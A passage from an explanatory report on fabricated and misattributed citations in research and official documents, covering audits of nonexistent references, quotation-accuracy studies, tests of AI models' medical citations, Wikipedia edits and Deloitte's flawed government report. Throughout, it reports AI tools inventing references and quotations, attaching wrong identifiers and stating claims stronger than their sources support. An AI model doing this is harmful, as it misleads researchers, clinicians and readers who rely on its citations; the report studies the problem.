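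The software marked 84 of 1,340 quotations in yellow or red, and when the researchers checked these by hand, 79 were wrong. The model had invented 37 of the 79 and attributed 36 to the wrong source. The researchers did not check the green quotations by hand, so it is unclear how many false ones the software missed. A green underline also means only that the words appear in the source, not that they support the writer's point.

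The effect on people's behaviour is less clear. Participants hovered over citations and underlined quotations 21 times on average, six times as often as in the plain version. But 95% of those hovers were over the new underlines, and hovers over the numbered citations fell from 3.5 per person to about 1.2. Participants opened 2.6 source documents on average, up from 1.8, but that difference could have been chance. Their trust in the system rose from 4.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Some of that increase may have been justified, since the colours separated most of the false quotations from the rest, but it didn't come from reading many more sources.

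### Leaving the page

All these designs direct the reader to a source, but the source may be unreliable. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to evaluate an article about bullying from the American College of Pediatricians and an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, and could search anywhere online. The academy has 64,000 members. The college has a few hundred and split from the academy over adoption by same-sex couples, though its name suggests a mainstream medical body.

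The fact-checkers left the college's page after an average of 32 seconds to look up the organisation. One left after eight seconds and read the article only after learning about the split. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading because the checkers opened new browser tabs beside the original page. All ten fact-checkers judged the academy more reliable.

Seven of the ten historians, who evaluate sources for a living, never investigated who was behind the site. Eight left the first page, after 88 seconds on average, but moving to another page on the same site often taught them little about the organisation. Five of the ten would not say which organisation was more trustworthy. Among the students, 60% chose the college.

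The historians did better when they read like fact-checkers. Two left the page within half a minute and quickly identified the college's political position. Another task used a website about the minimum wage that a public relations firm for the restaurant and hotel industries had set up through a research institute. All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six historians did so, in about 6 minutes, as did 40% of the students. Readers who leave the page also need some skill at searching. One historian, searching for information about the site, separated the words of its name and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

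These groups were small, and the fact-checkers were doing something close to their daily work. The tasks also tested whether people could find out who was behind a website, which is only part of checking a claim.

Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the end of the bullying article, and most of the seven took them as a reason to trust it. One said, "These are all academic journals", but the ten references included two Yahoo News blogs, an online dictionary and an advocacy group.

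## Audits of references that do not exist

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the errors and knew where they were. Nobody has a list of the errors in published work, but an auditor can look up a paper's references long after peer review and count those that do not exist. Several teams have published such audits. Their totals differ widely, largely because they searched for different things, but every team that compared years found an increase.

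### The excess over earlier years

The largest audit, by Zhao and colleagues, covers 111 million references. The researchers counted the references whose titles matched no known work, then measured how much the share of such references had risen since language models came into general use. They did not try to decide whether each reference was fabricated.

The researchers built an index from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and used software to search it for the title of each reference. This matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the others cited news reports or other non-academic material, and after a language model filtered these out, 2.33% remained unmatched. A second attempt at reading the titles cut this to 1.54%. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if the search found a clear match, or if several papers cited a work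 with the same title.

Some real works still fail every search, because the databases do not cover them or the software misread the title. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used that share as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models. If 1.0% of references matched nothing in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were fabricated, although nobody could tell which of the unmatched ones they were.

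This avoids treating every failed lookup as a fabrication, as the first version of İlter's study did. But it assumes that the baseline would otherwise have stayed level. If authors had begun citing more obscure works, the excess would include those too. Such works are unlikely to explain most of the excess, because the unmatched share rose in all four archives the team examined. On arXiv, the excess was also larger in subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing.

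| Archive | Contents | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Preprints are papers that authors post online, usually before a journal has reviewed them. If the trends continued to December, papers added to the four archives in 2025 contained 146,932 fabricated references. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined a random tenth of recent papers, so the annual figure depends heavily on that sample. Zhao and colleagues consider the annual figure a minimum, partly because their method counts any reference with a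 real title as genuine.

### A much lower count in The Lancet

Also in May 2026, The Lancet published an audit of PubMed Central by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues. *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, a press release from Topaz's school, Columbia Nursing, reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references that the team verified. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

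These rates are far below Zhao's for the same archive. Papers in Zhao's sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% comes to nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51 per 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

Most of the gap may come from which references the audits checked. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed index gives each article. An invented article has no such number, so the audit could find a fabricated reference only if a person or program had attached another article's number to it. The audit left out 28.5 million references without an identifier, about 12 per paper. If a little over 1% of those were fabricated, the two audits would agree. That rate would be high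 for biomedicine but lower than Zhao's figure for SSRN.

Topaz's filters may also have missed some fabricated references among those they covered, since the team did not measure how many got through.

Review articles, which summarise other research, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. In a Chinese-language interview with Lin, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026), Topaz said that reviews have longer reference lists and that researchers often use AI to summarise literature. Because these rates are per paper, longer lists could explain some of the difference even if each reference were no more likely to be fabricated.

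Both teams date the steepest rise to the middle of 2024. Topaz points out that biomedical papers are usually published 100 to 200 days after submission, so papers written with early chatbots would have appeared late. That delay can't explain the same timing on arXiv, where preprints normally appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest another cause, the arrival of AI search and research assistants that produce citations automatically.

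### Conference papers

Ansari studied 100 NeurIPS references found by GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI text and false references. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues describe a scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Their article gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. Ansari uses 53, which is 1.1% of the papers scanned.

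GPTZero had a commercial interest in the result. It advertises its tool in the article, and it said that ICLR, another machine-learning conference, had hired it to check submissions (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). However, the company says that an employee verified every reference the software flagged, and it published all 100 in full, so outsiders can look them up. The list includes some real papers with the wrong authors, because the company counts an altered author list as a hallucination if a person would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

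Using their own software, RefChecker, Russinovich and colleagues found a much higher rate at the same conference. In 2025, about one NeurIPS paper in 20 contained at least two references that were probably fabricated, whereas GPTZero listed about one in 90 as containing at least one. The rate was similar at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, and some award-winning papers also had probable fabrications. RefChecker ignores wrong years and venues and flags a reference only if the work does not exist or the author list is substantially wrong, so the higher rate is not due to a looser definition.

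The two teams applied different standards of proof. GPTZero listed only confirmed cases and says it found hundreds in all. RefChecker searches the web again for references it can't resolve, and its developers call the results likely fabrications. GPTZero's list is therefore a minimum, while the estimate of one in twenty probably includes some false alarms.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from the language-technology conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They concentrated on references that mention arXiv or one of the field's conferences, because good records exist for both. Software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers then checked each paper's flagged references by hand, stopping if they found a fabricated one. They found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest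 conference, 3.7% of papers had at least one.

In this study, only 5% of the papers with one flagged reference contained a fabrication, compared with 77% of those with four or more. But two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flags, so an editor who investigated only heavily flagged papers would save a lot of time but miss most of the affected papers.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, audited a smaller field more strictly. They started with 113,588 references from 5,225 papers on computing education, narrowed these to 464 suspects, and searched for each by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches found no matching record and some detail was provably false. Thirty references in 14 papers met this test. The audited papers went back to 2021, but all 14 with fabricated references dated from 2025 or 2026, as one would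 expect if language models were the cause. At the field's main conference, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### Why an invented reference survives a glance

Ansari sorted GPTZero's 100 references by their most obvious fault and judged 66 to be completely invented. One cites "Leveraging large language models for financial forecasting" in volume 9 of the *International Journal of Financial Technology*, which does not exist. A reviewer who checks only whether the title suits the subject will see nothing wrong with the reference.

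Another 27 mix real and false details. One names nine engineers who published a paper together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, journal volume and page numbers. A specialist who recognises the names may not check the other details. Zhao and colleagues found that familiar names are common in fabricated references. When the listed authors were real, they had on average 68.8% more publications than those listed in comparable genuine references.

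In four cases, the most obvious fault was a working identifier that belonged to another work. One reference to a paper on "few-shot learning" has an arXiv number that opens a real paper with a different title and authors. Ansari recorded the same fault as a secondary feature of 29 more references, so a reviewer who checked only that the link opened a paper could accept all 33.

Two of the last three were unfinished templates with placeholder names, which a reader would notice at a glance. The other credited a researcher named Nanda with an article that resembles several real ones by Neel Nanda.

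Ansari did this sorting alone, using GPTZero's notes, under a procedure that required both a main and a secondary category for every reference. That requirement partly explains the paper's most striking result, that all 100 references were false in more than one way.

The proportion of complete inventions also varies between audits. Denny and colleagues found no trace of the cited work for 13 of the 30 fabricated references they identified. The other 17 had a real title with at least some false authors. In İlter's audit of survey papers, only 4 of the 13 fabricated references were untraceable, and the rest combined details of real publications. These samples are small, but they suggest that the two-thirds share of complete inventions at NeurIPS may not apply elsewhere.

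A reviewer who searches for a wholly invented title finds nothing, which is a clear warning. If the title is real but the authors are false, the search finds a genuine paper, and the reviewer must compare the names to catch the error. One of Denny's examples gives the right title and conference for a paper on training school teachers, but all four authors are wrong and no paper in the proceedings starts on the page it gives.

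The hardest case in İlter's audit is a reference to a paper called Self-Refine. The arXiv number is correct, so the link opens the right work, but the authors are invented and the title has "with GPT-4" added. İlter's software compared author names and still flagged only two of the nine references that combined real details. Someone had to read the entries to find the other seven.

### How many get through review

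A pass-through rate is the share of errors that remain after a review. Audits of published papers alone can't establish this rate, because calculating it requires knowing how many errors there were before the review. Zhao and colleagues estimated two such rates.

The researchers obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. From such data, they estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references pass moderation. If the ratio of 4.5 held throughout, rejected manuscripts contained only about 6% of all references but 21% of the fabricated ones.

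Moderation therefore removes more fabricated references than random rejection would. This is probably because moderators screen for other faults, and papers with those faults also tend to have fabricated references, not because anyone looks the references up. The 78.8% doesn't measure how many fabrications a person would find when asked to check a reference list.

The other estimate comes closer to measuring peer review. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with the versions that journals later published. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' fabricated references. Referees, editors, copy editors and authors had all had a chance to remove them, and the authors themselves may have removed some of the 14.7% that disappeared.

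This figure covers only preprints that became journal articles. If a referee noticed a false reference and the journal rejected the paper for good, the data do not include that success. Suppose 100 preprints each contain one fabricated reference and journals publish only 50 of the preprints. At a survival rate of 85.3%, about 43 fabricated references reach print, so the pass-through rate for the whole group is 43%. Journals reject papers for many reasons, so referees would not have spotted every fabricated reference in the 50 unpublished preprints.

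The survival figure could also be too high if some of the unmatched references were real works that the databases missed. Nobody has a reason to delete a correct reference, so including these would make fabricated references seem to survive more often than they do. We cannot multiply the two rates to follow references from preprint to journal, because one rate describes arXiv and the other bioRxiv.

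Sakai and colleagues found signs that conference reviewers filter out some papers with nonexistent references. They ran their software on 3,097 submissions from 2025 that authors had agreed to make public. In the February round, which supplied the ACL conference, 30.3% had at least one flagged reference, compared with 17.7% of the papers published at ACL. In the May round the figure was 24.3%, compared with 18.8% at EMNLP. These differences are weak evidence of filtering, since most single flags are false alarms.

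Papers with four or more flags give a better comparison. They made up 1.4% of the public submissions from 2025. Only 77 published papers from the two years combined had that many, so the share among published papers from 2025 was at most 0.7%. If the public submissions were typical, a heavily flagged paper was at most about half as likely as the average submission to be published with that many flags. But only 17% of submissions were public, and the published total includes workshop papers that went through a different process. Reviewers may also have rejected the flagged papers for other weaknesses.

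In PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues found the lowest fabrication rate in the top tenth of journals by scientific impact and the highest in the bottom tenth, as might be expected if more selective journals let fewer fabrications through. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

Topaz became interested in the subject when a journal editor questioned a false reference in his commentary. He had used a chatbot to polish the text and, knowing that such tools invent references, had checked every citation. The chatbot still added a false one, which he missed through several rounds of revision. Catches like the editor's rarely leave a public record, so nobody knows how common they are.

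### Whether a false reference matters

The NeurIPS board responded to GPTZero's findings in a statement that Goldman quotes. It said that even if language models had caused incorrect references in 1.1% of papers, the content of those papers was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. The board also said it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations.

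At least one reference on the list seems to fit the board's explanation. After GPTZero published it, the researchers who had cited it said a mistake had occurred in generating it and supplied details of a genuine preprint with the same first author. But Shmatko and colleagues point out that the conference's policy treats hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance.

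In the statistics blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) argues that conferences should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result, because authors cite earlier work as evidence. Jessica accepts that accidents happen. A friend, rushing to meet a deadline, asked a model only to fix the formatting of a correct reference list, and the model added a non-existent paper with the friend named as one of its authors.

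Jessica does not think such accidents excuse authors who leave no time to check. She argues that machine-learning researchers know models invent references, so those who don't check have decided that accuracy is not a priority. In her view, the board "signal[s] tolerance" and encourages others to take the same risk when it suggests that the papers may still be sound. She cares less about whether NeurIPS corrects or retracts the 2025 papers than about what it will accept in future.

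Sakai and colleagues oppose penalties for authors whose papers have already been accepted. They argue that authors may have copied a false entry from a database without using AI, that reviewers accepted the papers for their substance, and that authors can publish corrections. Ansari disputes the claim that such errors are as harmless as misprints. He argues that a reader can still find a work whose author's name is misspelled, but that other researchers may waste time searching for a work that doesn't exist or copy the invented reference into their own papers.

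The two sides are partly answering different questions. One false reference in a list of 40 is weak evidence that a proof or an experiment is wrong, but much stronger evidence that the authors did not check that reference. How much readers should distrust the rest of the paper depends on whether papers with fabricated references also contain more errors of other kinds.

There are some signs that papers with fabricated references also have other problems. The arXiv moderators rejected such papers disproportionately, without auditing their references. In İlter's audit of 50 papers, one of the two papers with the most fabrications also had the most faulty identifiers, and the other had the most titles that only partly matched a real work. Neither finding shows that the papers' results were wrong, and none of these audits tested that.

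An invented reference may have no effect in an introduction but could mislead a doctor if it supports a treatment recommendation. Columbia Nursing reports that some of the fabricated references Topaz's team found already appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. Topaz told Lin that the team had not followed patients and could not say how much harm such references had caused. At the time of the team's audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

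### False references in the databases

A fabricated reference can become harder to detect after publication. Google Scholar builds some of its entries from the reference lists of other papers, so it may list a work only because someone cited it. An author who searches for an invented title can then find an entry, take it as confirmation and cite the work too. The entry now has another citation and looks more credible to the next person.

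Sakai and colleagues traced a case in which Google Scholar listed "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", by three named authors, as a paper from the 2024 ACL conference. The conference published no such paper, but at least two later papers cite it. Errors in entries for real works spread in the same way. A wrong arXiv number for a report on safe machine learning appears in hundreds of citations.

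Tay, a librarian in Singapore, reports that 41.5% of the 97 researchers in the GhostCite survey paste ready-made references into their papers without checking them. A false reference may therefore have been copied, so it does not prove that a paper's authors used AI, although the sharp rise in false references since 2024 would be hard to explain without it.

Zhao and colleagues found that references to works known only from other papers' citations have increased steeply since 2024 in all four archives. They may have undercounted fabricated references, because they accepted a title if several papers cited it. An invented work that enough authors had copied would therefore count as real.

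Databases can also make correct references look false. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. The most common cause, in 229 cases, was an error in the publisher's data. The printed paper was correct, but the electronic record had dropped an "et al." or split a name at an accented letter.

Sakai and colleagues advise authors to take references from primary sources, such as arXiv or a conference's own archive. The same advice suits reviewers. A search result with only a title and a citation count shows that someone has cited the work, but the reviewer still needs to find it.

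## Audits of errors that a reference lookup cannot find

A paper can misreport its sources even when every reference is real. Since the 1980s, medical researchers have measured "quotation accuracy" by comparing claims with the articles cited to support them. A "quotation" in these studies is any claim attributed to a source, whether paraphrased or verbatim.

### How often authors misreport their sources

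In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies totaling 32,074 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way.

A major error seriously misrepresents the source. One article stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. A minor error gets a detail wrong without contradicting the claim, for example by reporting "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Major errors affect 8.0% of quotations and minor ones 7.8%. Some studies also count secondary quotations (5.3%), in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another paper. These rates come from different sets of studies, so they do not add up to the total.

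Most of the quotations came from peer-reviewed research articles, so referees and editors left these errors in. Major errors are about thirty times as common as the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimated in PubMed Central (0.27%), although the first rate is per quotation and the second is per reference. The error rate did not change measurably between 1984 and 2022, so nearly all of these errors were made without language models.

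*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis of 28 studies, reported a much higher total of 25.4%, with 11.9% major and 11.5% minor errors. Many studies had counted every wrong quotation but divided by the number of references, even though authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average. When Baethge and Jergas corrected this for the same 28 studies, the total fell to 17.0%, so the difference between the two analyses does not mean that authors became more careful. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* made a similar correction for original research articles and reported 14.5%.

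Seven of the 46 studies report how well their judges agreed, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.73. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each call 17% of quotations wrong. They would agree on 72% of quotations by chance, mainly because both accept most of them. A kappa of 0.73 then means that they actually agree on 92%. But of the 17 quotations in every 100 that one judge calls wrong, the other would accept about four, or more than a fifth.

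### AI answers to medical questions

SourceCheckup (Wu et al., *Nature Communications*, 2025) automates this kind of check for AI answers to medical questions. A language model judges whether the web sources cited in an answer support its statements. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), 50% to 90% of the answers from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its statements lacked support.

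An answer fails if any of its statements fails, so error rates look worse for whole answers than for individual statements. If 10% of statements lacked support and were spread at random, 41% of answers with five statements would contain at least one unsupported statement.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested three models newer than GPT-4o (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) on unsettled biomedical research questions. The models could search databases, and only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations were to works that did not exist. GLM-5.1 then compared each claim with the title and abstract of the cited work and judged that 15.9% of the real citations did not support their claims. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the figure at 10.6%. Some of the citations GLM-5.1 judged were its own, but both judges rated those the worst.

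Some of these failures involve a wrong identifier rather than a misreading of the source. One model's output included the right trial name and the roughly correct claim that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%. But the PubMed identifier in the citation belongs to an eye study that does not mention vaccines.

Most of the errors that Shin and colleagues found in AI-written cardiology reviews were also mismatched identifiers, according to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026). Three models with web search wrote 270 reviews containing 8,050 references. Problems appeared in 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 77% of the faulty references, the identifier led to a different article. A full source lookup would catch these mismatches, so the error rates mostly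 do not measure unsupported claims.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and required a word-for-word quotation after every claim. A program checked whether each quotation was genuine, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether it supported every part of the claim. The table shows results for six of the models, as shares of each model's total claims.

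| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support in the quotation or elsewhere in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

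For the first five models, a reviewer who searched the guidelines for the quoted words would nearly always find them, but the quotation often supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the passage it quoted recommends aspirin without giving a starting week.

The last column shows that the sections the model had read usually contained the missing support. Most of these failures are therefore errors in linking claims to sources, and the claims themselves may be sound. Most models did better when explicitly asked for quotations that cover every point.

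Other failures would mislead a reader more. Across the 14 models, 7,049 claims had a genuine quotation. In 420 of them (6%), the model made a recommendation stronger than the guideline did, extended it to more patients, or presented an association as a cause. In at most 120 others, the quotation supported no part of the claim or contradicted it. The test also favoured the models, because the researchers had GPT-4o mini write the questions from the guidelines so that the guidelines would contain the answers.

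GPT-5 mini did better than both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, so newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences, which need more support, but it still did worse than GPT-5.4 when Zhang and colleagues compared claims of similar length. None of these audits tested GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

### Cited sentences on Wikipedia

The clearest contrast between looking up references and opening them comes from Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, mostly through university courses. It used Pangram, a detector of AI text, to check 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022, and Pangram flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

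Wiki Education had expected invented references, but its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports them in only 7% of the 178 flagged articles. More than two thirds contained plausible sentences that failed verification because the real, relevant-looking sources they cited did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Looking up the references would have exposed about 12 articles, while opening the sources exposed at least 119.

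The staff also learned that a quick reading had told them little, because most of the edits they reverted had seemed acceptable until they tried to verify them. University instructors often came to the same conclusion when they tried to verify their own students' text, even though they knew the subject.

Wiki Education does not report how often its staff agreed, how many sentences they checked or which chatbots wrote the text. It also gives no failure rate for the 2,900 articles that Pangram did not flag, so we can't tell how much worse the AI-written articles were than other beginners' work. The medical studies suggest that some human-written sentences would have failed too, but a failure in nearly every sentence is far above the 16.9% found in those studies.

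Wiki Education's follow-up six months later, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that chatbots still frequently cite sources that don't contain the claim. The share of student work that Pangram flags has fallen to just above 10% since the organisation began sending warnings and training editors. This suggests that students are using less AI text, but it isn't evidence that the text has become more reliable.

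### Why the rates are hard to measure

An auditor can usually answer yes or no to whether a cited paper exists, but the paper may support a claim fully, partly or not at all. In Jeong's results table, 37.4% of citations fully support their claims, 46.7% partly support them and 15.9% do not support them. If partial support counts as failure, the failure rate rises from 15.9% to 62.6%. The share with partial support is uncertain, because Jeong gives it as 28.1% in the text. For Claude Opus 5, Zhang and colleagues found that 99.7% of claims with genuine quotations had at least partial support, but only 37.8% had full support.

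Auditors also need access to the sources. Suppose an auditor can open only 70 of 100 cited papers because the rest are behind paywalls, and finds that 7 of the 70 do not support their claims. Depending on the other 30, the true rate could be from 7% to 37%. Abstracts are usually free, but they leave out details that a claim may depend on. Jeong repeated the check with the full text of 149 sources and got a failure rate of 16.1%, close to the original rate, though with a sample of that size the true rates could still differ by several points.

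Judges agree more when the question is narrow. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers separately compared 70 claims with the short quotations beside them and reached a kappa of 0.85. The model acting as judge agreed with them about as well. Jeong's judges compared each claim with a whole abstract. The two models had a kappa of 0.76 on a sample of 118, but people without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did, with kappas of 0.29 and 0.51. Experts have not yet settled which were right, and the models' agreement does not settle it because both may misread abstracts in the same way.

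*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had six models judge 624 pairs of claims and sources. A program could determine whether each link opened, but the models disagreed on whether the source supported the claim in 115 pairs (18%) and on whether it was relevant in 263 (42%).

An apparent false alarm is sometimes a reasonable objection. The AI auditor that caught all the widened claims in the *ScientistCrew* manuscript also flagged two sentences that the developers had not altered. Both stated a mechanism for which the paper gave arguments but no measurements, and the developers concede that a careful co-author might have flagged them too.

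Baethge and Jergas' 8.0% for human authors and Jeong's 10.6% or 15.9% for AI do not show that AI cites less accurately, because the audits used different judges, definitions and subject matter. To compare them fairly, the same judges would have to check human and AI text on the same subject without knowing which was which.

### Mistakes outside the references

Published papers also contain errors in calculations, proofs and tables. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 to look for them. They used one model to list possible mistakes on points with a clear right or wrong answer, and a second to filter out false alarms. They ran the checker on 2,500 papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR.

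Specialists had reviewed and accepted all these papers, but the checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them and an average of 4.7 per paper. More than half concerned mathematics. Most were minor, but one faulty step in a proof invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results.

Any reader could have seen some of the mistakes. For example, one paper gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. But another paper said a dataset contained 30 million pairs when it has about 0.3 million, which a reviewer could discover only by knowing the dataset or looking it up.

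The researchers examined 316 flags that the checker raised in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. Every paper had at least one flag that the checker had marked as potentially serious, so this figure may not hold for papers with only minor flags. Many of the false alarms came from misread formulas, including a lost square root sign. The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held generally, an average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes, and the checker would raise 4.7 flags, of which 3.9 would be correct.

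The researchers agreed less with the checker about which mistakes were potentially serious. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker flagged 76 and the researchers flagged 86, but only 62 were on both lists.

The number of flags per paper has risen at all three venues, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS (55%), from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR (27%), and from 5.0 in 2022–2023 to 5.5 in 2025 at TMLR (10%). Bianchi and colleagues did not record which authors had used language models, so these counts do not establish that the models caused the rise. Submissions to ICLR also grew, from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, and the researchers point to rushed deadlines and overworked reviewers.

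The way the researchers measured errors could also have contributed to the rise. Since 2024, NeurIPS has required authors to put appendices in the main file, which gave the checker more text to search in recent papers. The rise remained when the researchers limited the search to the first ten pages. But they give one precision figure for all years together, so a growing share of false alarms could still explain part of the rise. Comparing papers written with and without AI in the same year and field would be a better test of the cause.

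### A real study cited for too much

*To Err Is Human*, by Bianchi and colleagues, is itself easy to overstate. A draft report might say that AI writing tools have increased errors in published research by 55%, and cite the paper with every bibliographic detail correct. A checker can apply the four questions to that sentence.

A reference lookup checks whether the source exists, which a quick search can confirm, and whether its authors, title and date match the citation. It checks nothing else, so a reference that meets both conditions passes.

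The third question is whether the source supports the claim. A hurried checker searches the paper for "55", sees that the abstract reports a 55.3% increase in mistakes, and approves the sentence. "Published AI Papers" in the subtitle means papers about AI, but a checker could take it to mean papers written by AI and think it confirms the sentence. A checker who reads the whole abstract will see that the 55% applies to one conference and that nothing there attributes the increase to writing tools. Evidence-checking review should catch the error at this step if the checker compares the whole claim with the source, not just the number. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues had the source on screen and still missed most of the figures that broke the rules for what counted.

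The author might then change the sentence to say that errors in NeurIPS papers rose by 55% between 2021 and 2025. This nearly matches the abstract, so it could pass the third question. To answer the fourth, whether the document fairly represents the evidence, the checker has to read beyond the abstract. The rises at ICLR and TMLR were much smaller. The figures also count errors flagged by software, and about a sixth of the flags were wrong in the papers that people examined. A fair version would say that an AI checker flagged 55% more apparent mistakes per paper at NeurIPS in 2025 than in 2021, that the increases at two other venues were smaller, and that the cause was not tested.

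## Documents that passed institutional review with AI errors in them

Audits count errors across thousands of papers but rarely show what any one paper's reviewers did. Individual cases sometimes do, because a scandal can force an organisation to release its letters and emails. In each case in the table, an organisation published a document with false references, and an outsider exposed them.

| Document | Errors reported | Who exposed them |
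|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's review of welfare penalties for the Australian government, July 2025 | Books and articles that do not exist, and an invented quotation from a court case | A law academic |
| The "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health, from the US government, May 2025 | At least seven studies that do not exist, in a report with 522 footnotes | Reporters |
| Deloitte's health staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, May 2025 | Papers that do not exist | Reporters |
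| KPMG's report on the benefits of AI, 2025 | 40 of 45 citations inaccurate | GPTZero |
| South Africa's draft national AI policy, 2026 | At least six of 67 references made up | Reporters |
| US funding notices on teenage pregnancy, June 2026 | Five of seven citations on one subject | An opposing lawyer |
| KPMG's report on research integrity for an Australian agency, August 2023 | A book chapter that does not exist | Retraction Watch |

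The first case is the best documented, because two Australian government departments have released their correspondence with the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte.

### How the errors got into the Australian report

In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pauses in their payments. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Errors in the report became public in August.

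In a letter dated 2 September, Deloitte explained how the errors arose. The Department of Finance released the letter under freedom of information law in *FOI 25-26/084*. Just before finishing, the team had used two generative AI tools, ChatGPT and Deloitte's own MyAssist, which runs OpenAI models. It asked the AI to shorten a summary of a court case. It also supplied the draft citations with a complete list of sources, and asked the AI to complete the citations in a standard style. Deloitte classed both jobs as publishing tasks, which may be why staff did not treat the results as new claims that needed checking.

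Deloitte has given two accounts of its review. In the September letter, it said it had trained everyone on the team to review AI output against source materials, and that staff had reviewed this output, correcting some errors and missing others. Six weeks later, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to DEWR in a letter, writing that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements could be true if staff read the output but did not open the sources. If they skipped that check, we cannot tell from this case how many errors it would have caught.

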